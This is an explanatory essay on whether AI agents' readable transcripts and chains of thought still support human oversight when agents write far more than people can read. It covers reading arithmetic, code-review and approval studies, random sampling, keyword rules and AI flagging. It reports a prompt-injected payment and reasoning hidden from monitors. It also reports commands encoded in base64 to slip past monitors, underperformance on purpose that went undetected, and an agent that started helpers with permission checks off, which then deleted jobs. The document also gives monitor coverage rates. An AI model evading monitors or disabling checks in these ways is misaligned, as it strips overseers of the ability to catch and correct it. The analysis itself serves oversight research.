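# When AI systems keep readable records that no one has time to read

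## What it means for an AI system's records to be readable

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or messages. The stored record of its run is called a transcript, or in some sources a trajectory. It contains the agent's actions, their results and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote along the way. Much of this text is ordinary English, and several AI developers and safety researchers rely on that because people can follow a system that plans and reports in words, and can catch it when it goes wrong. But a large company may now run so many agents at once that their text reaches its staff mostly through other AI systems, which select and summarize it. It is an open question whether designing systems to be readable still helps people understand them when AI does nearly all the reading.

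### One run on the page

Take an invented case. A company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, and one afternoon it pays an invoice that it should have held back. The transcript might contain these entries among several hundred others:

| Part of the record | What stands on the page |
|---|---|
| Plan | Match each open invoice to a purchase order. Pay the matches. List the rest for Dana in accounts. |
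| Chain of thought | No order for invoice 4471. The supplier's site tells customers to settle first. I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to. |
| Tool call | send_payment(invoice="4471", amount="1840.00", currency="EUR") |
| Result | status: accepted |
| Message to the bookkeeping agent | Invoice 4471 has gone out, please close it. |
| Metadata | 14:02:07; 611 tokens; payment limit EUR 2,000 |

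The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out in words before it acts or answers. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The last sentence of the chain of thought comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities. The paper gives it as an example of what models write when they fall for a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider plants in text the agent will read. Every other entry in the table looks like routine bookkeeping. Someone from accounts who read all six entries would probably see the problem within a minute.

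Real records contain much the same things. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists plans and rationales, the inputs and results of each call to a tool or model, messages between agents, timestamps and costs, and permissions. It also warns that a detailed log may not give enough evidence. For example, if the logging software in the invoice case kept the payment call but not the text of the supplier's page, nobody could later tell what the instruction was.

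### Text as the working medium

The invoice transcript is legible in principle, meaning that a competent person could understand it given enough time and context. A system has the stronger property of legibility by construction when its developers have designed it to do its work through records people can read. In the example, the agent uses its chain of thought to work out what to do about invoice 4471, and the bookkeeping agent closes the invoice because it received the message in the table. Without that text, the work would stop. An after-the-fact explanation is an account that a tool or model produces later of a system whose workings were not readable, and the system would have run the same without it.

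*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes the two approaches. Developers can intervene in training to keep a model's reasoning readable, or they can train another model to translate whatever the first one produces into text that a monitor can use. Even if the translation is very good, a person who reads it has to trust that it accurately reports what the first model did.

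Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information in an upper layer can return to a lower one only through the tokens the model has written, which it then takes in as input. A long enough chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through written tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls this the externalized reasoning property, meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks the model must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default. The architecture forces the model to write something down, but the model writes it in English only because it was trained on human text. Korbak and colleagues consider it lucky that models reason in natural language rather than in opaque strings of numbers.

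The readability of a model's reasoning is partly luck, but OpenAI also made a design decision to preserve it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods hold up in new situations. OpenAI rewards the model for good outcomes and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. When the company released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, both to avoid pressure to supervise it and to stop others from training their models on it.

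The intended reader of these records was a machine from early on. Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model even to score how easily a reader could follow the text and how much of the needed reasoning it covers. The paper also raises the possibility that AI monitors could understand chains of thought that people cannot.

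"Readable" can therefore cover three quite different conditions:

- A person could read the record.
- A person does read it.
- A person reads an AI's account of it.

Designing records to be readable doesn't ensure that anyone will read them. Whether Dana in accounts opens the invoice transcript depends on how busy she is, and perhaps on an AI reader, a model that reads records on people's behalf and flags, classifies or summarizes them. Flagging a record means marking it as one that may need a person's attention. If the AI reader reports that the afternoon's payments were routine, Dana has a belief about them and no particular reason to open the transcript.

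### The argument from volume

The worry about this arrangement has four steps, and evidence of a different kind bears on each.

1. Readable records help people understand a system only if someone reads them. Unread records can do other kinds of good, since a monitor can block a suspicious action with no person involved. They can also wait in storage for an investigator, and an investigation after a real incident tests how much they are worth by then.
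2. The amount of text grows with the number of agents, while people's reading time does not. The test is arithmetic on tokens and reading speed. For a sense of scale, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to a company figure cited by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.
3. So AI must do most of the reading. This does not quite follow, because people could read a random sample. A sample is a fine way to learn what agents typically do and a poor way to find one bad payment in a million. The test is how companies choose the records that a person sees. It turns on recall, the share of the records that matter which a search or an AI reader finds, and on precision, the share of flagged records that do matter.
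4. So people's understanding of the system depends on the AI reader. How heavily it depends is a matter of what gets lost when AI condenses long records, and of whether anyone can check the result. Long records call for a hierarchical summary, a summary made from summaries of parts, in as many layers as the length requires, and a detail that drops out of the bottom layer will not normally reappear above it. The hardest thing to check is an absence claim, a statement that something does not occur anywhere in the records, which no single quotation can prove.

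If checking turns out to be cheap and reliable, relying on an AI reader may be no worse than relying on a good index. (Whether someone who has only the index understands the book is a further question, and partly a philosophical one.)

Whether records are readable also depends on why people read them. One reason is to notice trouble. Korbak and colleagues observe that when models exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data, they often write this in their reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's sabotage". A reader who only wants to notice trouble needs to see the right transcript in time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring for the company's internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The monitoring covers all of the model's work with tools and pages people who can stop it. The person on call can respond usefully without understanding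 the whole system.

Explaining an event is a different task because the reader already knows that something happened and works backward. The order of steps matters, and so do entries that looked harmless when the agent wrote them. Researchers who test models do this on a small scale when they read the reasoning after a failed test to find out whether the model lacked the ability or the testing software had a bug. In the invoice example, an explanation would need both the supplier's page and the chain of thought, so a flag that pointed only to the payment would be just a starting point.

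The third use is steering, which means deciding what the agents should work on, what they may do without asking, and whether to retrain or withdraw a model. These decisions require an overall picture that no single transcript contains, so an AI reader that is excellent at raising alarms may not help much. Steering also gets harder as agents take over more of the planning. Pistillo and colleagues argue that once agents set research priorities, staff may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why.

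### Where the worry comes from

Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), written about a world of broadcasting and photocopiers, argues that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. In passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon adds that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He urged his friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

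Simon's answer was an information condenser, his name for a system that "listens and thinks more than it speaks". In a further passage, which *Information and Attention* quotes, he tells designers that the crucial question about such a system is "how much information it will allow to be withheld" from everybody else, and that they should stop starting from what it will supply. By that standard, an AI reader that turns a hundred thousand transcripts into one page does very well. But any problem it missed would be in the withheld text. Simon's second remedy was delay. His father had taught him never to sign in the presence of a salesman, because by the next day one has found the hole in the argument. Delay works better for a single sales pitch than for agents that run around the clock, because by the next day they have produced more transcripts.

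In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this concern to whole institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labor and thought. If AI gradually replaces both, people could lose their influence over these systems, even without a sudden takeover. Oversight fails in this account because AI labor would probably run on a scale "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", a point for which they cite Paul Christiano (2019). Citizens can question a human official, but AI decisions in government might be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review that did take place "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". In the extreme case, people would live under rules that they cannot follow without AI help.

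This is an argument about incentives, and it includes no measurement of how much anyone reads. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. The narrower worry about reading would still apply if models stopped improving tomorrow and companies kept running the agents they have.

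Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, apply the worry to AI companies. People there see a small part of what agents do, usually after other agents have reviewed it. Because agents produce so much work so quickly, reviewers must either approve work they have not properly examined or give the review to yet more agents. Their report is advocacy aimed at policymakers, and its figures come from voluntary disclosures in which each company uses its own metrics. But some of the people running these companies say similar things. The report quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the United Nations Security Council that AI could move "so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening".

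### Whether the text reflects the model

Written reasoning may also not reflect what drives the model. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it does, and monitorable when a monitor can use it to detect misbehavior. Monitorability is the more practical standard, because an incomplete chain of thought can still reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) holds that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. According to Korbak and colleagues, a monitor has more reliable evidence when a task is hard enough that the model has to write its reasoning down. On other tasks, the monitor depends on the model's tendency to think out loud, and the written reasoning can look innocent while the reasoning that matters takes place in the model's internal computation.

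OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability fell relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls this a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

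The decline also makes some favorable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. OpenAI counts this, along with other evaluations, as evidence of better alignment, and may well be right. But if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, less revealing text could also have lowered the count, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

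Pachocki gives three reasons why developers are less and less able to rely on the method. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. New architectures could increase how much they do unwritten. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the approach until no one could read a model's reasoning at all.

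Better training methods or an industry standard on architecture might fix some of these problems, but neither would shorten the transcripts. A faithful chain of thought takes as long to read as a misleading one, so we can treat volume as a separate problem. From here on, we assume that the text is faithful and that anyone who opens the invoice transcript will learn why the agent paid.

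## How much AI systems write and how much of it people can read

Someone in accounts can read the six invoice entries in about a minute. The several hundred entries around them take longer, and a company keeps many such transcripts. A simple formula turns an amount of text into hours of reading:

reading hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ words per minute ÷ 60

Multiplying by 0.75 converts tokens to English words, and dividing by 60 converts minutes to hours. For the reading speed, we can use the average from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300.

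Suppose a team has to read 1,300 transcripts, roughly the number investigators faced after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. If each transcript has 3 million tokens (an assumption; real transcripts can be much shorter or longer), the total is 3.9 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion words. Reading them at 238 words a minute would take about 205,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the job would take one person about 100 years.

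Reading time grows in proportion to the number of agents. One transcript of the assumed length takes 158 hours to read, or nearly four working weeks, and ten take most of a year. If each of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work in August 2026 left one such transcript, reading them all would take about 2,400 working years. Halving the assumed length would halve all these times. A person can read about 150,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so keeping up with 30,000 agents that each write that much a day would take 30,000 full-time readers.

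Reading speed matters less than one might hope. Brysbaert's review also reports older figures for different kinds of reading, and they give these totals for the same 3.9 billion tokens:

| What the reader is doing | Words a minute | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the word that doesn't fit, in college-level paragraphs | 130 | 188 |
| Learning a text for a multiple-choice test | 200 | 122 |
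| Reading non-fiction in the ordinary way | 238 | 102 |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 54 |
| Scanning for a particular word | 650 | 38 |

The figures for learning, skimming and scanning are estimates by Ronald Carver, who thought that readers switch between distinct speeds for different tasks. Brysbaert finds evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning, so those rows are rough. The figure of 130 comes from a test that students took in 1978, and it may be the closest of the five to searching a transcript for problems. Beyond about 1,000 words a minute, people miss much of the meaning, and even at that speed the job would take 24 years.

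The formula has another weakness, because much of a transcript isn't prose. It contains code, file listings and pages the agent looked up, and 0.75 words per token is a poor guide to how long code takes to read. Much of the text also repeats, and people don't reread the same listing every time it appears. If readers could safely skip nine-tenths of the text, the hundred years would shrink to ten. But they would need to know which parts to skip, and in the invoice case the important sentence was among entries that looked like routine bookkeeping.

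Dividing the record among more readers would get it read sooner but would help less with understanding it. A hundred people could finish in a year, but each would have read only one percent of the record. If an agent in one person's share acted on a message from an agent in someone else's, the two readers would have to find each other to piece together what happened.

### What happened when the output doubled

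The best evidence of what people do when AI output exceeds their reading time comes from code review, because software companies log it. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague customarily reviews before the author merges it into the shared code. It is usually far shorter than the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so code review is an easy case for human readers.

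In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, it attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

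| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew even faster than the number per developer, to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. The logs don't show whether reviewers read carefully before approving without a comment. But if they had doubled their careful reading, they would probably have commented more often.

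The fall from 89 to 68 percent in the share of pull requests that colleagues reviewed also understates the growth in unreviewed work, because the total number of pull requests grew. If 89 percent was the rate in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI's work than with other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. Human review became less common for all work, and the company kept up by sending work to automated reviewers and, late in the period, approving some changes automatically.

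The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because something broke, fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-labeled change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If thinner review had let through a lot of broken code, engineers would have had to undo or repair much of it, so these figures are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. We would also see these figures if the AI reviewers reviewed code well.

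Revert rates show less about slower kinds of damage. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, and fewer people were looking. As pull requests multiply, a constant share of reverts also means more of them. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and his colleagues add that revert rates miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have used its AI label more on safer changes. A revert rate also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the program, since code can run without a fault for years while nobody on the staff could explain how it works.

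This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a chief technology officer who wanted results, so other firms may well have changed less. The evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code from 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 percent. But it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't explain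 the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in the open-source projects it studied, most pull requests by people working with AI close without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code, whose work one would expect to be checked most closely, got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. When AI-written code is reviewed, it seems to take more effort than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase in rounds, but did find more comments and longer waits.

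### What people miss when they do read

We can't tell from a log of reviews how much the reviewers saw. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent browses the web for a person. It lists the agent's plan and each of its actions, with summaries in between and screenshots alongside.

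In the opening study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time and checked its work as they saw fit. They got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect the tuna appetizers from a website, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save on annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Participants complained that the text was long and repetitive, and several doubted what the agent was doing but chose not to check. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website.

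The pizza error was different. The log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Reading the log more closely would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

The researchers next tried three shorter records: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written justification with links to screenshots, and what they called a specification, which combined a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. For each design, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

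| Design | Wrong answers that people caught | Right answers that people accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Justification with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart shows the agent's process most clearly, but people caught the fewest errors with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the steps looked reasonable or that they would have done something similar. An agent can make mistakes while carrying out a sensible plan, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show them. People caught more errors with the specification, but they also took the longest with it and went back to the full record more often than with the other designs. Each design had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

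For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist and the assumptions into the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

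People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. Participants also caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. All of these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants, and the effect on speed could be zero. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark next to it. The researchers suspect that the check marks raised people's confidence.

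The participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, even though they knew their job was to judge the answer, had only one fairly short run to read, and could look things up on the web.

### How developers decide what to read

People who use agents regularly have found their own ways of coping. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and almost all 17 used agents several times a week.

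One developer in the study reads and approves every line the agent writes. The developer attends meetings where other people make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works, and considers it "extremely problematic" not to know. Reading to understand code this well takes a lot of time, and several participants said that code is slower to read when you haven't written it yourself. Some also felt they had to review everything again after each fix because the agent might have changed other things, whereas a transcript of 3 million tokens doesn't change while someone reads it.

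Most of the others rarely watched the agent work, and most never went looking for its reasoning. One liked having the reasoning there, to get a feel for the agent's thinking, but cared only about what it had done at the end. When they reviewed finished work, they relied on shortcuts:

- If the plan looked good, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
- If the tests passed, they took the code to be correct.
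- They ran an eye over summaries and outputs for anything odd.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent.

The shortcut about plans is the same mistake participants made with the flowcharts. Dhanorkar and colleagues think people settle for good-enough oversight because agents will always produce more than people can follow, not because people are lazy. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made watching less necessary. They put effort in earlier, by writing instructions, setting limits and working out the plan with the agent, which produces text a person can finish reading.

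The last shortcut shows signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces with less checking than it deserves. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, after admitting to being no judge of Go. So two people in the same small study read every line, and only one of them was in a position to know what the lines did. (A company's review log would show the same entry for both.)

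### Approving by habit

A permission prompt gives a person much less to read, because the agent shows one command and asks whether it may run it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97 percent.

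A careful reader would approve nearly all commands, since most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which more strongly suggests that they read commands less closely. A plan arrives once, describes what is about to happen and is worth disputing, unlike the hundredth command of the day, though some of the rejections must also be matters of taste. At some point, 62 percent of users have turned the approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

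Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In total, 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

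Anthropic published these numbers to justify a product change. From August 14, an automated classifier approves or blocks actions in new sessions for most individual and team customers. In the experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own files would probably do better than 13.6 percent. The classifier also had an easy test, because the commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded at the time that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment suggests that few people stay that careful through a long session.

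The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else, including the agent's plain-language reasoning, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In the invoice case, the classifier would receive Dana's instructions and the EUR 1,840 payment, but not the agent's sentence about the website.

### Why people miss rare things

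Part of the falling catch rate may have little to do with AI. People overlook things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the classic demonstration, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

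The task was equally hard each time, and only the frequency of targets changed. A searcher has to decide when to stop searching an image and report that nothing is there. If the last fifty images were empty, stopping early was right every time, so people learn to stop sooner. They also need more evidence before they report a target, so they dismiss as clutter an ambiguous shape that they would have called a hammer when hammers were common. Unlike automation bias, this low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on trust in a machine. Baggage screeners and radiologists face the same problem.

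As agents get more reliable, their remaining errors should become harder for people to catch, though fewer should get through overall. By the 2005 figures, a reviewer who reads a thousand pieces of work misses 16 of the 100 bad ones if one in ten is bad, and 3 of the 10 bad ones if one in a hundred is bad. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the agent. The reviewer reads a thousand items in both cases but stops 84 bad ones in the first and only 7 in the second, which makes the reviewer's salary harder to justify.

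It is unclear how far the effect carries over from pictures to text. A volunteer looks at each picture briefly and knows what a tool looks like. Someone reading a transcript spends minutes or hours on it and may not know what form a problem will take, so they should be more likely to miss it. But text also has advantages over a cluttered image. A sentence such as the agent's admission about the website stands out once someone reads it, and a serious problem will often leave traces in several places, so a reader who misses one may notice another.

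The permission experiment is the closest test with text, and its fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the low-prevalence effect. Boredom or a wish to finish the session could also explain the fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so a long run of prompts was also a long run of harmless ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of session length from the effect of dangerous commands being rare. Separating them would require sessions of equal length with different numbers of dangerous commands. The testers also missed far more than the volunteers in the 2005 study, most likely because nobody had asked them to search for anything.

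The Magentic-UI studies suggest the same thing, even when errors are common. In the last study, half of the answers were wrong, and people still accepted 11 out of 24. They would probably accept a larger share in an ordinary workplace, where most of an agent's work is fine.

One bad transcript among 1,300 is a rate of less than a tenth of a percent, far lower than any Wolfe and colleagues tried in that experiment. If readers missed it only as often as the volunteers missed tools that appeared one time in a hundred, a team that spent the full hundred working years reading would still have a 30 percent chance of finding nothing wrong with the bad transcript.

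## How samples and AI flags decide which records a person sees

A company with thousands of agents has to choose which of their transcripts its staff will read. It can pick some at random, search all of them for fixed signs such as a keyword or a payment above a certain size, or have an AI read them and flag the ones that look wrong. Anthropic combines all three, and a bad transcript can be filtered out at each stage before a person sees it.

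### Random samples

Suppose that a fraction p of all transcripts is bad and that someone reads n of them, picked at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − p of being harmless, so the chance of finding at least one bad transcript is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one transcript in a hundred is bad, reading 50 gives about a 40 percent chance of finding one, and reading 300 gives a 95 percent chance. If one in a million is bad, reading 300 gives a 0.03 percent chance.

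The formula also helps when every transcript in the sample is fine. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean transcripts, a reader can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all transcripts are bad, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample of that size less than one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the reader would need about 3 million clean transcripts.

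The 1 percent bound from a clean sample of 300 hardly depends on the total number of transcripts, which makes sampling attractive for large collections. But 1 percent of 10 million is 100,000, so a collection that size could still contain tens of thousands of bad transcripts. One person would also need 24 working years to read the sample at the 3 million tokens per transcript assumed earlier. If each transcript took only an hour, 300 would take under two months, and 3 million would take 1,500 working years.

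The rule of three also assumes that the reader recognizes every bad transcript. If readers miss 30 percent, as the volunteers in the visual-search experiment did when targets were rarest, the bound becomes 3/(0.7n). After 300 transcripts, that raises it only from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. But if the reader can't recognize a problem at all, reading more transcripts can't establish any bound on how common it is.

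Sampling works well for things that agents do often. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents acted on their own against real targets on the internet, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Reading 35 of the 122 transcripts at random would give a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the same ten were scattered among 10 million other transcripts, a reader would need to read more than 2.5 million for the same chance, so it helps a great deal to know which batch to sample.

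Sampling can also limit what an AI reader sees. rud.is lists the share of internal traffic covered by Anthropic's two offline monitors, which are models that read records after the agent has acted.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
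| Tool calls with a real effect, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

This is a sensible use of a limited budget if the company has guessed correctly where trouble will occur. But according to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in traffic where the monitor read only 0.2 percent of transcripts. At that rate, if agents produce ten bad transcripts, the monitor has about a 2 percent chance of reading at least one. They would have to produce roughly 350 for that chance to reach 50 percent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the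 lowest rates may be out of date.

Some AI activity never enters the pool of records that people sample or AI systems flag. In one case that rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

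### Fixed rules

A fixed rule can check every record the company keeps, because a text search takes very little computing power. It gives the same result each time, and anyone can read the rule to see why it picked a transcript. The categories in Anthropic's table depend on such rules. Software checks whether a record comes from a known scaffold or contains signs of tool use, and the result determines how likely a monitor is to read the record.

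Rules are limited because someone has to think of them in advance. A search for "sabotage" would catch a model that writes "Let's sabotage", but it would also return many harmless records at an AI company, where researchers routinely test models for sabotage. It would miss the invoice transcript, because the agent wrote only that the website had instructed it. A search for "instructed me" would find that sentence, along with every transcript in which an agent followed instructions from Dana.

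A better rule for invoice 4471 would flag any payment that has no matching purchase order, regardless of the agent's written reasoning. Accountants used rules like this long before there were AI agents. This rule would catch the payment even if the agent had left no reasoning behind, but it would miss the payment if the agent had first created a false purchase order.

Covering more records doesn't make up for a bad rule for choosing which ones to read. A larger random sample will include some of the transcripts a smaller one missed, but a keyword search misses the same kind of transcript however many it covers. Agents can also write text that a search won't match. OpenAI has caught internal agents encoding commands in base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits, to get around its monitors. A search for suspicious commands would miss these unless the person who wrote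 the search had thought to decode them first.

### AI flags and false alarms

An AI reader can flag a transcript for its meaning, so nobody has to guess the agent's wording. We can describe its performance with recall, precision and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless records it flags. When bad records are rare, an AI reader with a low false-positive rate can still have very low precision.

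Suppose an AI reader checks 10 million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. It flags 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the good ones.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The AI reader correctly classifies 99.9 percent of the harmless transcripts, but fewer than 1 percent of the transcripts it flags are bad, because harmless transcripts far outnumber bad ones. A person who reads 50 randomly chosen flagged transcripts will find an average of 0.45 bad ones, and has a nearly two in three chance of finding none.

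Flagging still raises the share of bad transcripts in what the person reads from one in 100,000 to about one in 112, so someone reading the same number of transcripts will see about 900 times as many bad ones. But one in 112 is rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to apply, and a reader who has gone through dozens of false alarms may well dismiss the real flag too.

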